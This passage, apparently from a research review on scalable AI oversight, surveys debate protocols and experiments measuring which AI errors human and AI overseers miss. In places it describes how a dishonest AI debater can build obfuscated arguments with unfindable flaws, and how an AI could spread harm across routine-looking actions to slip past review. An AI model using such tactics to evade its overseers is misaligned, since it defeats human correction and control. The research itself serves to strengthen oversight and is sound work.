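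To settle the matter, researchers could plant errors in realistic work, have experts rate their severity without knowing which ones the overseers caught, and compare miss rates across levels of severity with the overseers' time held fixed. They would need to run the test once with naturally occurring mistakes and once with errors chosen by people or models trying to get past the overseers, because the optimistic view might be true only of the first kind. Each test would also need many severe errors, since a miss rate of 0.01% is hard to distinguish from 1% in a small sample.

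Buhl and colleagues want studies of where people make systematic mistakes, starting in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. They warn that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check, which include many of the questions a developer would want the AI's help with.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is supposed to help with hard questions by directing the judge to the weak step in an argument. But in trials with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

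The simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some value X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but can't say which without finding a factor, which would take an impractical amount of computing. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, because almost every small range the judge looks at contains no factors, so the dishonest argument looks sound nearly everywhere.

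Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is hard. They worried more about the physics questions they had been studying, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, some of the subclaims are probably false, but neither side knows which.

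A judge can't reject all long arguments, since honest ones can be long too. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the error only 10% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

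This is a concrete reason to expect that better oversight will leave errors in the hard cases. Debate might greatly improve verdicts on questions with short or robust arguments without improving verdicts on questions that depend on long, fragile ones. It is less clear whether those questions are also the high-stakes ones. Barnes and Christiano offered their view about important decisions as a belief rather than a measured result, and Buhl and colleagues list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted.

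### Turning errors into refusals

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a human judges one small claim directly. The prover is rewarded for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's error.

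Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't easily exploit these estimates, because it doesn't know which one to challenge. A subclaim picked at random is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. In code review, a reviewer could similarly doubt a tangled piece of code without pointing to a specific bug, and the programmer would have to supply enough tests to overcome the doubt.

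Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong. Even if the errors tend to occur together, the chance that they overturn the majority is at most 4%. But if a proof depends on all 100 of its steps, a 1% doubt about each can add up to certainty that the proof fails somewhere. Stability is so hard to define correctly that the original main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed in 2026.

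When the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if the argument is correct and both AIs know the answer. Buhl and colleagues describe this as returning no answer, which they consider safe but not useful.

Suppose 50 questions out of 1,000 have only unstable arguments, and the AI would have answered 20 of those wrongly. Refusing all 50 prevents 20 errors and loses 30 correct answers. If the question is whether to release a powerful new model, and no answer means no release, that is probably worthwhile. But if someone has to decide anyway, people must answer the 50 questions without the AI's help, which they needed on these questions, and they could easily make more than 20 mistakes. In either case, a test that scored only the answered questions would show higher accuracy.

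Refusals don't account for all the remaining errors, either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a well-trained prover answers all but a small share of questions correctly, but their theorem doesn't limit how much harm the remaining errors can do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for the same class of stable problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the human's final judgement as correct, so their proof doesn't cover errors caused by a systematic human blind spot.

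### Oversight as a matter of cost

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks people pay too much attention to cases where an overseer can't judge the AI's work. He argues that more often, people could understand any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for them to do so. On this view, better oversight methods are valuable mainly because they provide the same quality of checking in less human time.

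If Shlegeris is right, improvements on easy cases can indirectly help with hard ones. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours to check 10,000 actions, or six minutes each. A new tool lets them check the 9,900 routine actions in three minutes each, with no loss of quality. That takes 495 hours, so even if the tool is useless on the 100 difficult actions, reviewers have about five hours for each, fifty times as long as before.

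Reviewers have to know which 100 actions deserve their time. That is easier than spotting the errors, because the stakes are often obvious from the task. A reviewer can tell that a change to a bank's login system matters more than a change to the colour of a button without knowing whether either contains a mistake. This seems a better reason for optimism than the hope that severe errors will be easy to notice, because it only requires high-stakes tasks to be easy to recognise. Choosing actions by their stakes works less well if an AI spreads the harm over many actions that each look routine, or if nobody can tell in advance which research result will matter.

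Shlegeris says his argument doesn't apply to actions so subtle that checking them would cost more than the AI project's entire budget. In that case, it makes no difference whether people call the problem one of cost or of ability. One example is an obfuscated argument whose flaw would take an impractical amount of computing to find. He doesn't expect the first transformative AI systems to be much smarter than people, and he thinks it implausible that their dangerous actions will be that subtle. But he thinks it very plausible that those actions will be too subtle to catch with the amount developers actually spend on checking each one.

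Time, like money, limits how much review a developer can do. An agent may sit idle while it waits for a reviewer to approve a risky action, which puts pressure on the developer to shorten the review. Slow verdicts also delay retraining, which makes k larger in Christiano's formula. Five hours of careful review can therefore increase the damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it, unless the reviewers finish before the AI acts.

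## Experiments with human overseers

Extra review time only helps if people use it to look for mistakes. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Before researching each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After the research, they were more confident in its answer, even when it was wrong.

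Participants did move further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. But confidence in wrong answers rose even among the last 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people treated any claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong legal answer may cite a real statute, define its terms properly, and err only in applying it to the case, so most of what a reader looks up will be true.

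Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% of the main questions right, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten other people who did their research without seeing any AI answer also got 73%. Anyone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have got 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help, so better guidance might still work.

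In the paper's other experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, for about seven minutes per question. The chatbot's guess was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after, still below the chatbot's 75%. Half of the participants had first read arguments the chatbot wrote for both answers. Reading these did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it made people more accurate on the questions where the chatbot's guess was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

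People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's guess was wrong. In 20 of those, the chatbot ended up arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Looking for contradictions wouldn't help much against an AI that is wrong in the same way every time.

The researchers also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the AI on the rest. That approach works when people can answer questions the AI gets wrong. But it leaves the AI's errors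 uncorrected whenever the person doesn't know the answer, and such cases will make up a larger share of the AI's errors as it improves on questions people can already answer.

### When the AI is wrong half the time

The best-known evidence for debate comes from tests with a much less reliable AI. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, although short debates had failed to help people with reading questions in 2022. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

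The judges in those tests found the questions hard because they lacked the text, and an honest debater could fix that by quoting it. The results therefore provide little evidence about questions where everyone has the same information and nobody can find the flaw in an argument.

Making the consultant wrong half the time lets researchers see how the judge responds to equal amounts of good and bad advice. It also means a judge who trusts the consultant completely will score only 50%, whereas trusting a good AI completely would usually score well. The gain from a new oversight method can therefore depend heavily on how often the AI is right.

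Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of an AI's right answers to two-choice questions and catches 30% of its wrong ones. A new method raises the catch rate to 60% but also makes the overseer a little more suspicious, so they accept only 88% of right answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI errors | 500 | 50 |
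| Errors caught, old method | 150 | 15 |
| Errors caught, new method | 300 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected, old method | 50 | 95 |
| Right answers rejected, new method | 60 | 114 |
| Accuracy if nobody checks | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy, old method | 60% | 87% |
| Accuracy, new method | 74% | 86.6% |

The new method adds 14 points with the unreliable AI. With the reliable AI, it appears to do slight harm, and the overseer looks worse than no overseer, even though the overseer behaves identically in both tests. The new method catches 15 more of the reliable AI's errors but also rejects 19 more of its right answers, so it is worth using if missing an error is at least 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. In high-stakes work, missing an error is usually worse by a much larger factor.

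Real people would probably behave differently depending on how accurate the AI is. Someone who works with an AI that is right 95% of the time learns to trust it, and may then catch a smaller share of its errors than of those made by an AI that is wrong half the time. If so, a test with the unreliable AI would overstate both the catch rate and the gain in accuracy.

A more realistic comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no known published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Kenton and colleagues made the comparison in 2024 with weak AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but the judges did better with debate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right.

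### Accuracy on the items the AI got wrong

Shi and colleagues measured this split on a much larger scale. In July and August 2026 they collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on the 3,957 items they had selected from eight datasets. Each item received three judgements made without help and three made with each of two kinds of AI help. For each set of three, they counted the most common answer as the human answer.

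One kind of help was a list of three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. The list did not show which answer the model preferred. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about. Raters could change those answers and answered the remaining questions themselves.

The researchers also had each model answer every item on its own. They then calculated human accuracy separately for the items the model got right and the items it got wrong. The two figures combine into the usual one:

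> overall accuracy = (share of items the AI got right × human accuracy on those) + (share it got wrong × human accuracy on those)

Human accuracy on the items the AI got wrong is roughly the share of AI errors that people catch, because answering a two-choice question correctly when the AI is wrong means rejecting its answer. The table's rounded figures for items the AI got right are derived from the researchers' other results.

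| Raters | AI compared | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers | Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help | Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

The help made little difference to the overall figures because the raters who received it agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

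The Gemini comparison shows how accuracy can rise while more of the AI's errors get through. The share of items that raters got wrong and Gemini got right fell from about 14% to 7%, while the share that both got wrong rose from about 23% to 29%. If the raters' answers were final, accuracy would be two points higher, but over a fifth more of the AI's errors would remain. The share of the raters' errors that were on items Gemini also got wrong rose from 62% to 81%.

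Raters often overlooked a correct answer on their screens. In one item, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user asked about their own gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three raters who worked without help called that reply deceptive, which matched the answer key. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers said it wasn't deceptive, although the correct reading was on the list.

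This was common in the dataset on deception. When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the right one was also on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons probably persuaded them. Gemini's smaller questions left raters little to do on some tasks. In a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

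These comparisons between groups of raters don't prove that the help caused the differences. Shi and colleagues recruited raters separately for each condition and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On two datasets, the help also came from a weaker setup than the AI in the comparison, because only the model answering alone could search the web. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with candidate answers than without help.

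The items the AI got wrong weren't necessarily hard. People without help got more than a third of them right and probably found some easy. Mistakes on these items wouldn't necessarily do much harm either, since about half the items asked either which of two chatbot replies a particular person had preferred or whether statements about a culture were true.

Some of the AI's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the answer keys, which only had to be 90% accurate. If 10% of the answers in the keys were wrong, and the AI was right on all those items, those items would account for over a quarter of its apparent errors. On the preference questions, raters also didn't see the earlier conversation. In one of them, Sonnet criticised a reply for mentioning a movie without any context, and all three raters who had its help agreed with it, but the person who preferred that reply had seen the whole conversation.

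### Unsafe plans

One of the datasets, in which raters decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, comes closer to measuring severity. When detailed plans were unsafe, raters without help missed the danger 10.3% of the time. The miss rate was 18.8% for raters who saw candidate answers and 15.1% for those who worked through the smaller questions.

Most of this change did not show up in overall accuracy, because raters with help were more accurate on safe plans. On the test set, overall accuracy was 84.7% without help, 82.6% with candidate answers and 84.1% with the smaller questions. Raters who worked through the smaller questions made about as many mistakes as those without help, but more of their mistakes let a dangerous plan through rather than stopping a safe one.

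The severity claim predicts this pattern, if letting an unsafe plan through does more harm than refusing a safe one. But only 11 people supplied all the judgements without help on this dataset, compared with 21 and 43 in the other groups, so a few unusually careful people could account for much of the difference. The dataset also labels all unsafe plans alike, whether they would cause a fire or a minor cut. One label, which the researchers themselves call debatable, is that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

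People could still have improved the results considerably. On tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, raters without help correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the raters accepted. Across all the datasets, choosing the correct answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%.

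The researchers tested many rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 setups, even the best rule for each setup was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Three of the rules often missed the same useful human corrections. In the three datasets on unsafe actions and deception, about 59% of these corrections were missed by all three rules, compared with 3% or 4% in the other five datasets. One cause was that the AI was often consistently wrong. On each of 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times it was asked, so a rule based on its consistency kept that answer and rejected the raters' correct ones.

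Sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain would save them time but miss errors like these. Finding these errors may require choosing cases by their stakes, or checking a random sample of the AI's confident answers.

### Whose minds a debate changes

Carro and colleagues counted how many judges corrected a mistake after a debate and how many abandoned a right answer, because comparing overall accuracy before and after can hide these opposite changes. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Some people chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Others questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet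 4, a weaker model than the debaters, as a judge.

| | People, consultancy | People, debate | Claude Sonnet 4, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts | 80 | 92 | 190 |
| Accuracy before | 51% | 41% | 85% |
| Accuracy after | 49% | 58% | 79% |
| Initially wrong, then corrected | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Initially right, then misled | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |

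Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, a statistically significant gain. It misled far fewer of the people who had started out right than consultancy did, but it didn't correct a larger share of mistaken people. Of the 39 people who were wrong after the debate, 35 had been wrong from the start.

People's general beliefs about a topic also affected their accuracy. Some believed, for example, that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Among people with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than guessing. Among people with a true general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. The remaining errors were therefore more common among people whose general beliefs were false. That is different from a question being hard for everyone, and a second judge with different beliefs might well catch those errors.

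The paper's title contrasts people with weaker AI models, but part of the contrast comes from their different initial accuracy. Debate misled the same share of initially correct judges in both groups, but Sonnet started with many more correct answers that debate could overturn. If people had started at 85% accuracy, with the same chances of being corrected or misled, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about four points.

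A fairer comparison is between people with false general beliefs and copies of Sonnet told to hold such beliefs. Debate corrected 13 of 36 mistaken people but only 13 of 172 mistaken verdicts by Sonnet. This supports the view that people revise their beliefs more readily, but Sonnet was told both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so its verdicts may reflect those instructions. Other AI judges responded differently, and GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% when it had no assigned belief.

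The debates were short and about facts that a judge could look up. No outside expert checked the statements, and the verdicts had no consequences. The study is decent evidence that debate can correct mistaken people about unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't test long technical arguments, where a debater could hide a flaw.

### Faults that pass the tests

People can also miss a fault because nothing prompts them to look for one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two passed the tests but had a silent fault, which broke a less obvious requirement or caused a failure on an unusual input. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

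Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It also rose with experience, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

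Participants were mostly unaware of the faults they had missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent fault remained, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was somewhat more informative in the debate experiments, where Carro and colleagues found that verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were wrong 25% of the time, compared with 39% for all verdicts.

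The coding study is good evidence that better oversight leaves the remaining errors in the hardest cases, since people needed careful reading or extra tests to find most of the faults that remained. It doesn't settle whether those errors are also in the highest-stakes cases, because the researchers varied how visible a fault was and not how much harm it would do.

Visible failures may also remind people to check. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second group included only six people, and the tasks differed between the groups, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, people overseeing an AI that rarely fails visibly would have fewer reminders to look for its remaining faults.

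## Experiments with AI overseers: difficulty, the strength of the AI being checked, and shared mistakes

An AI model can check thousands of answers in the time a person takes to check a few, so experiments with AI overseers can sort errors into much finer categories than experiments with people. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then check one another's solutions.

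Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models, so most models usually get a hard problem wrong. The checking model saw a problem and one proposed solution, but no answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and declared the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers calculated the share of correct solutions it accepted and, separately, the share of wrong solutions it rejected (its catch rate), so that neither figure depends on how often the AI being checked is right.

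The checkers accepted more of the correct solutions as problems got easier. But the share of errors they caught was higher on hard problems for some checkers and lower for others.

The researchers' explanation is that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem its own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a correct solution. In one case, GPT-4o worked out 1/5 for a probability question and rejected a solution with the correct answer, 1/3. The same habit probably keeps the catch rate up on hard problems, because a checker that gets the problem wrong will still reject a different wrong answer, catching the error without knowing the right answer.

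This is evidence against the simple form of the concern, in which errors on hard problems remain because overseers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on easy problems and 300 on hard ones, and the overseer catches 60% of each. Then 40 and 120 remain, and hard problems account for 75% of the errors both before and after checking. The overseer's accuracy would still be lower on hard problems, because it rejects more correct solutions there. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the overseer was missing a larger share of the AI's errors on hard problems.

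Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict were an exception. They caught more errors on easier problems in all three subjects, which fits the concern that oversight leaves errors in the hardest cases. Both models were fairly small, but many of the strongest models now work this way, so the exception may be a better guide to current overseers than the main result.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

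The catch rate depended much more on which model had made the error. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors in mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly every checker showed the same pattern, including the two that reason at length. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one error, so harder problems alone don't explain why the strong model's errors were harder to catch.

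Weak models often exposed their errors by contradicting themselves. When asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Strong models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

So an error can be hard to catch even when the problem is easy to solve. A strong model's mistakes may be as hard to spot on easy problems as on hard ones, so an overseer who checks the hardest problems most carefully could miss the mistakes on easy ones.

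The fall in the catch rate can also cancel much of the benefit of a better AI. Suppose a weak AI makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers and the overseer catches 68% of them, leaving 96. If a stronger AI makes only 120 errors but the overseer catches 17%, about 100 remain. At these catch rates, the stronger AI has to make at least 61% fewer errors than the weak one for fewer to get past the overseer.

Those catch rates come from one checker and two of the models it checked, so the 61% isn't a general figure. Errors in the answer keys could also exaggerate the effect. A strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its supposed errors will be correct answers that the key marks as wrong, and a checker should accept those. This seems unlikely to explain all of the fall from 68% to 17%, but it could explain part of it.

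A better checker helps least on the hardest problems. Checkers that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at judging solutions to problems of medium difficulty, but little or no better at judging solutions to hard ones. This supports the claim that better oversight leaves the remaining errors in the hardest cases, but only for upgrades that replace a weak checker with a stronger one of the same type. Such an upgrade would mostly reduce mistakes on problems of medium difficulty.

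### Checking proofs step by step

Most of those problems had final answers that a checker could compare, but a proof has none, and one unjustified step can ruin it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of checking. It uses 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, with solutions written by three of the strongest models of 2025. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier wrong step, and they judged 58% of the steps to be right.

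The researchers then had 29 AI checkers grade the same work. The weaker ones accepted almost everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the faulty ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. A fairly strong open-source checker accepted the step, while the human expert pointed out that showing an equality at one point doesn't prove it in general.

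Pandit and colleagues had the three models check their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the models correctly judged a larger share of the steps than they had got right. The researchers concluded that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

But the verification rate is easy to raise above the solve rate. If six of the ten steps in a solution are right, a checker that accepts every step has a verification rate of 60%, exactly equal to the solve rate, and has caught nothing. If it catches one of the four faulty steps and wrongly rejects none, its verification rate is 70%. In general:

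> verification rate − solve rate = (faulty steps caught − correct steps rejected) ÷ all steps

Even GPT-4.1 would pass this test across the whole benchmark, since about 63% of its verdicts were right and 58% of the steps were correct. The result does show that the three models usually rejected more faulty steps than good ones, but not that they caught most of the faulty ones. Because each model checked its own work, the comparison also doesn't test whether a weak checker can oversee a stronger model. The weak checkers' results on the same benchmark suggest that it often can't.

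The benchmark also supports the finding about stronger models. All three models caught faulty steps most easily when they were written by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs.

### Which errors a better judge removes

Comparing two judges on the same items shows more directly how the remaining errors change when one overseer replaces another. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probability but no explanation. JEV costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra and was only 1.7 points less accurate on 4,850 items from three public benchmarks.

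The researchers measured each item's difficulty by how many of 13 other AI judges got it wrong. Both JEV and GPT-6 were right more than 99% of the time when all 13 were right, but only 9.6% of the time when at least 10 were wrong. JEV trailed GPT-6 only on items of medium difficulty, by 13 percentage points on those that three to five of the other judges got wrong and by 15 on those that six to nine got wrong.

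This is close to what the difficulty claim predicts. The hardest group had only 311 items, or 6% of the total, but the published accuracies imply that it contains about half of JEV's errors and 58% of GPT-6's. Its share rises because GPT-6 makes over 80 fewer errors than JEV overall, but no fewer in the hardest group.

Many of the errors in the hardest group may not be real, because when nearly every judge disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. In a sample of the researchers' own data, a person who couldn't see the official labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed the items that JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong. On HaluEval, a benchmark where judges decide whether an answer fits the supplied evidence, both had disagreed with the key on 26 of the reviewed items, and the evidence failed to support the key on 24 of those. Correcting the labels cut GPT-6's errors on 240 answers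 from 32 to 4 and JEV's from 30 to 10, which reversed their ranking.

The 13 other judges are also language models, several of them from the same companies, so counting their mistakes measures how hard an item is for that kind of judge. A person might find some of the same items easy. The method also shrinks the gap between JEV and GPT-6 on the easiest and hardest items. If both resemble the other judges, both will do well on items the others find easy and badly on items the others find hard, whatever the true difference between them. Guessing would get about half of these two-choice items right, so uncertainty alone can't explain 9.6% accuracy. Either something about the items misleads all the judges in the same direction or the labels are wrong.

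Sorting the items by what the judge has to do is more informative. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict was apparent from reading the text, for example when deciding whether a reply properly refused a harmful request. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, where a judge has to work something out. It was also more easily misled by style. When the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, JEV's accuracy fell by 9 points and GPT-6's by 2.

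JEV's confidence helped identify the items that were hard for it. In one test, the researchers accepted its verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 31% of items to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. This is the kind of saving Shlegeris hoped for, but the method can catch only the errors JEV makes with low confidence.

### When a second AI helps a weak judge

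If a weak judge struggles to spot a strong AI's errors, another strong AI might point them out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't win just by revealing text hidden from the judge.

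The experiment compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. Debate had no consistent advantage in earlier tests with AI judges, but here it helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

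| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

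Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when they had a critic.

Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and with only five pairings, general capability could explain the pattern. The conditions are still plausible, and a developer could test for both before relying on debate.

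Where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed little.

The judges' scores also ended up within three points of the critic's. The judges had largely adopted the critic's view, and when the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a wrong answer. So the errors that survived were probably largely ones the critic had missed. Since the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer, these may well include mistakes that the model tends both to make and to overlook.

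*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with disagreement resolution on graduate-level questions where two expert models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the two models tried to find the exact point they disagreed about, and either could switch sides. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

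The judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, where they did about as well as if they had chosen between the two experts at random. When the researchers compared judges of different strength using one pair of experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but was about 3 points worse for the stronger ones.

This result differs from the other experiment, where the most capable pairings gained most from debate, because disagreement resolution hardly uses the judge. The experts reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and one judge that the researchers tracked accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. This helps a weak judge, which no longer has to choose, but prevents a strong judge from making use of the argument.

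The final answers therefore depend on the experts. Always following the better expert of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved, but an overseer may not know which expert is better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are honestly trying to find the truth.

Disagreement resolution also changes how the remaining errors look. In a debate, the judge can at least see that two strong models disagree, and could send the question to a person. After disagreement resolution, both experts support nearly all of the wrong answers. The researchers call these cases agreement traps. The experiment excluded questions that both experts got wrong at the start, so it provides no evidence about mistakes they shared from the beginning.

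### How oversight changes as both sides improve

All these experiments compare particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, looked for a general relationship between the skill of an overseer and the skill of an AI trying to get past it. They treated oversight as a game with a winner and a loser, and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results:

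> chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in eleven. The ratings are specific to each game, and a model has separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. The researchers plotted these ratings against a general rating of each model's ability.

The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to follow a curve with three parts as its general ability increases. At first the rating stays at a floor, because the model is too weak to play sensibly and small improvements make no difference. Then the rating rises steadily with general ability. Eventually it reaches a ceiling, where the model already plays as well as anyone can, as adults do at noughts and crosses. The researchers found all three parts in a simple counting game.

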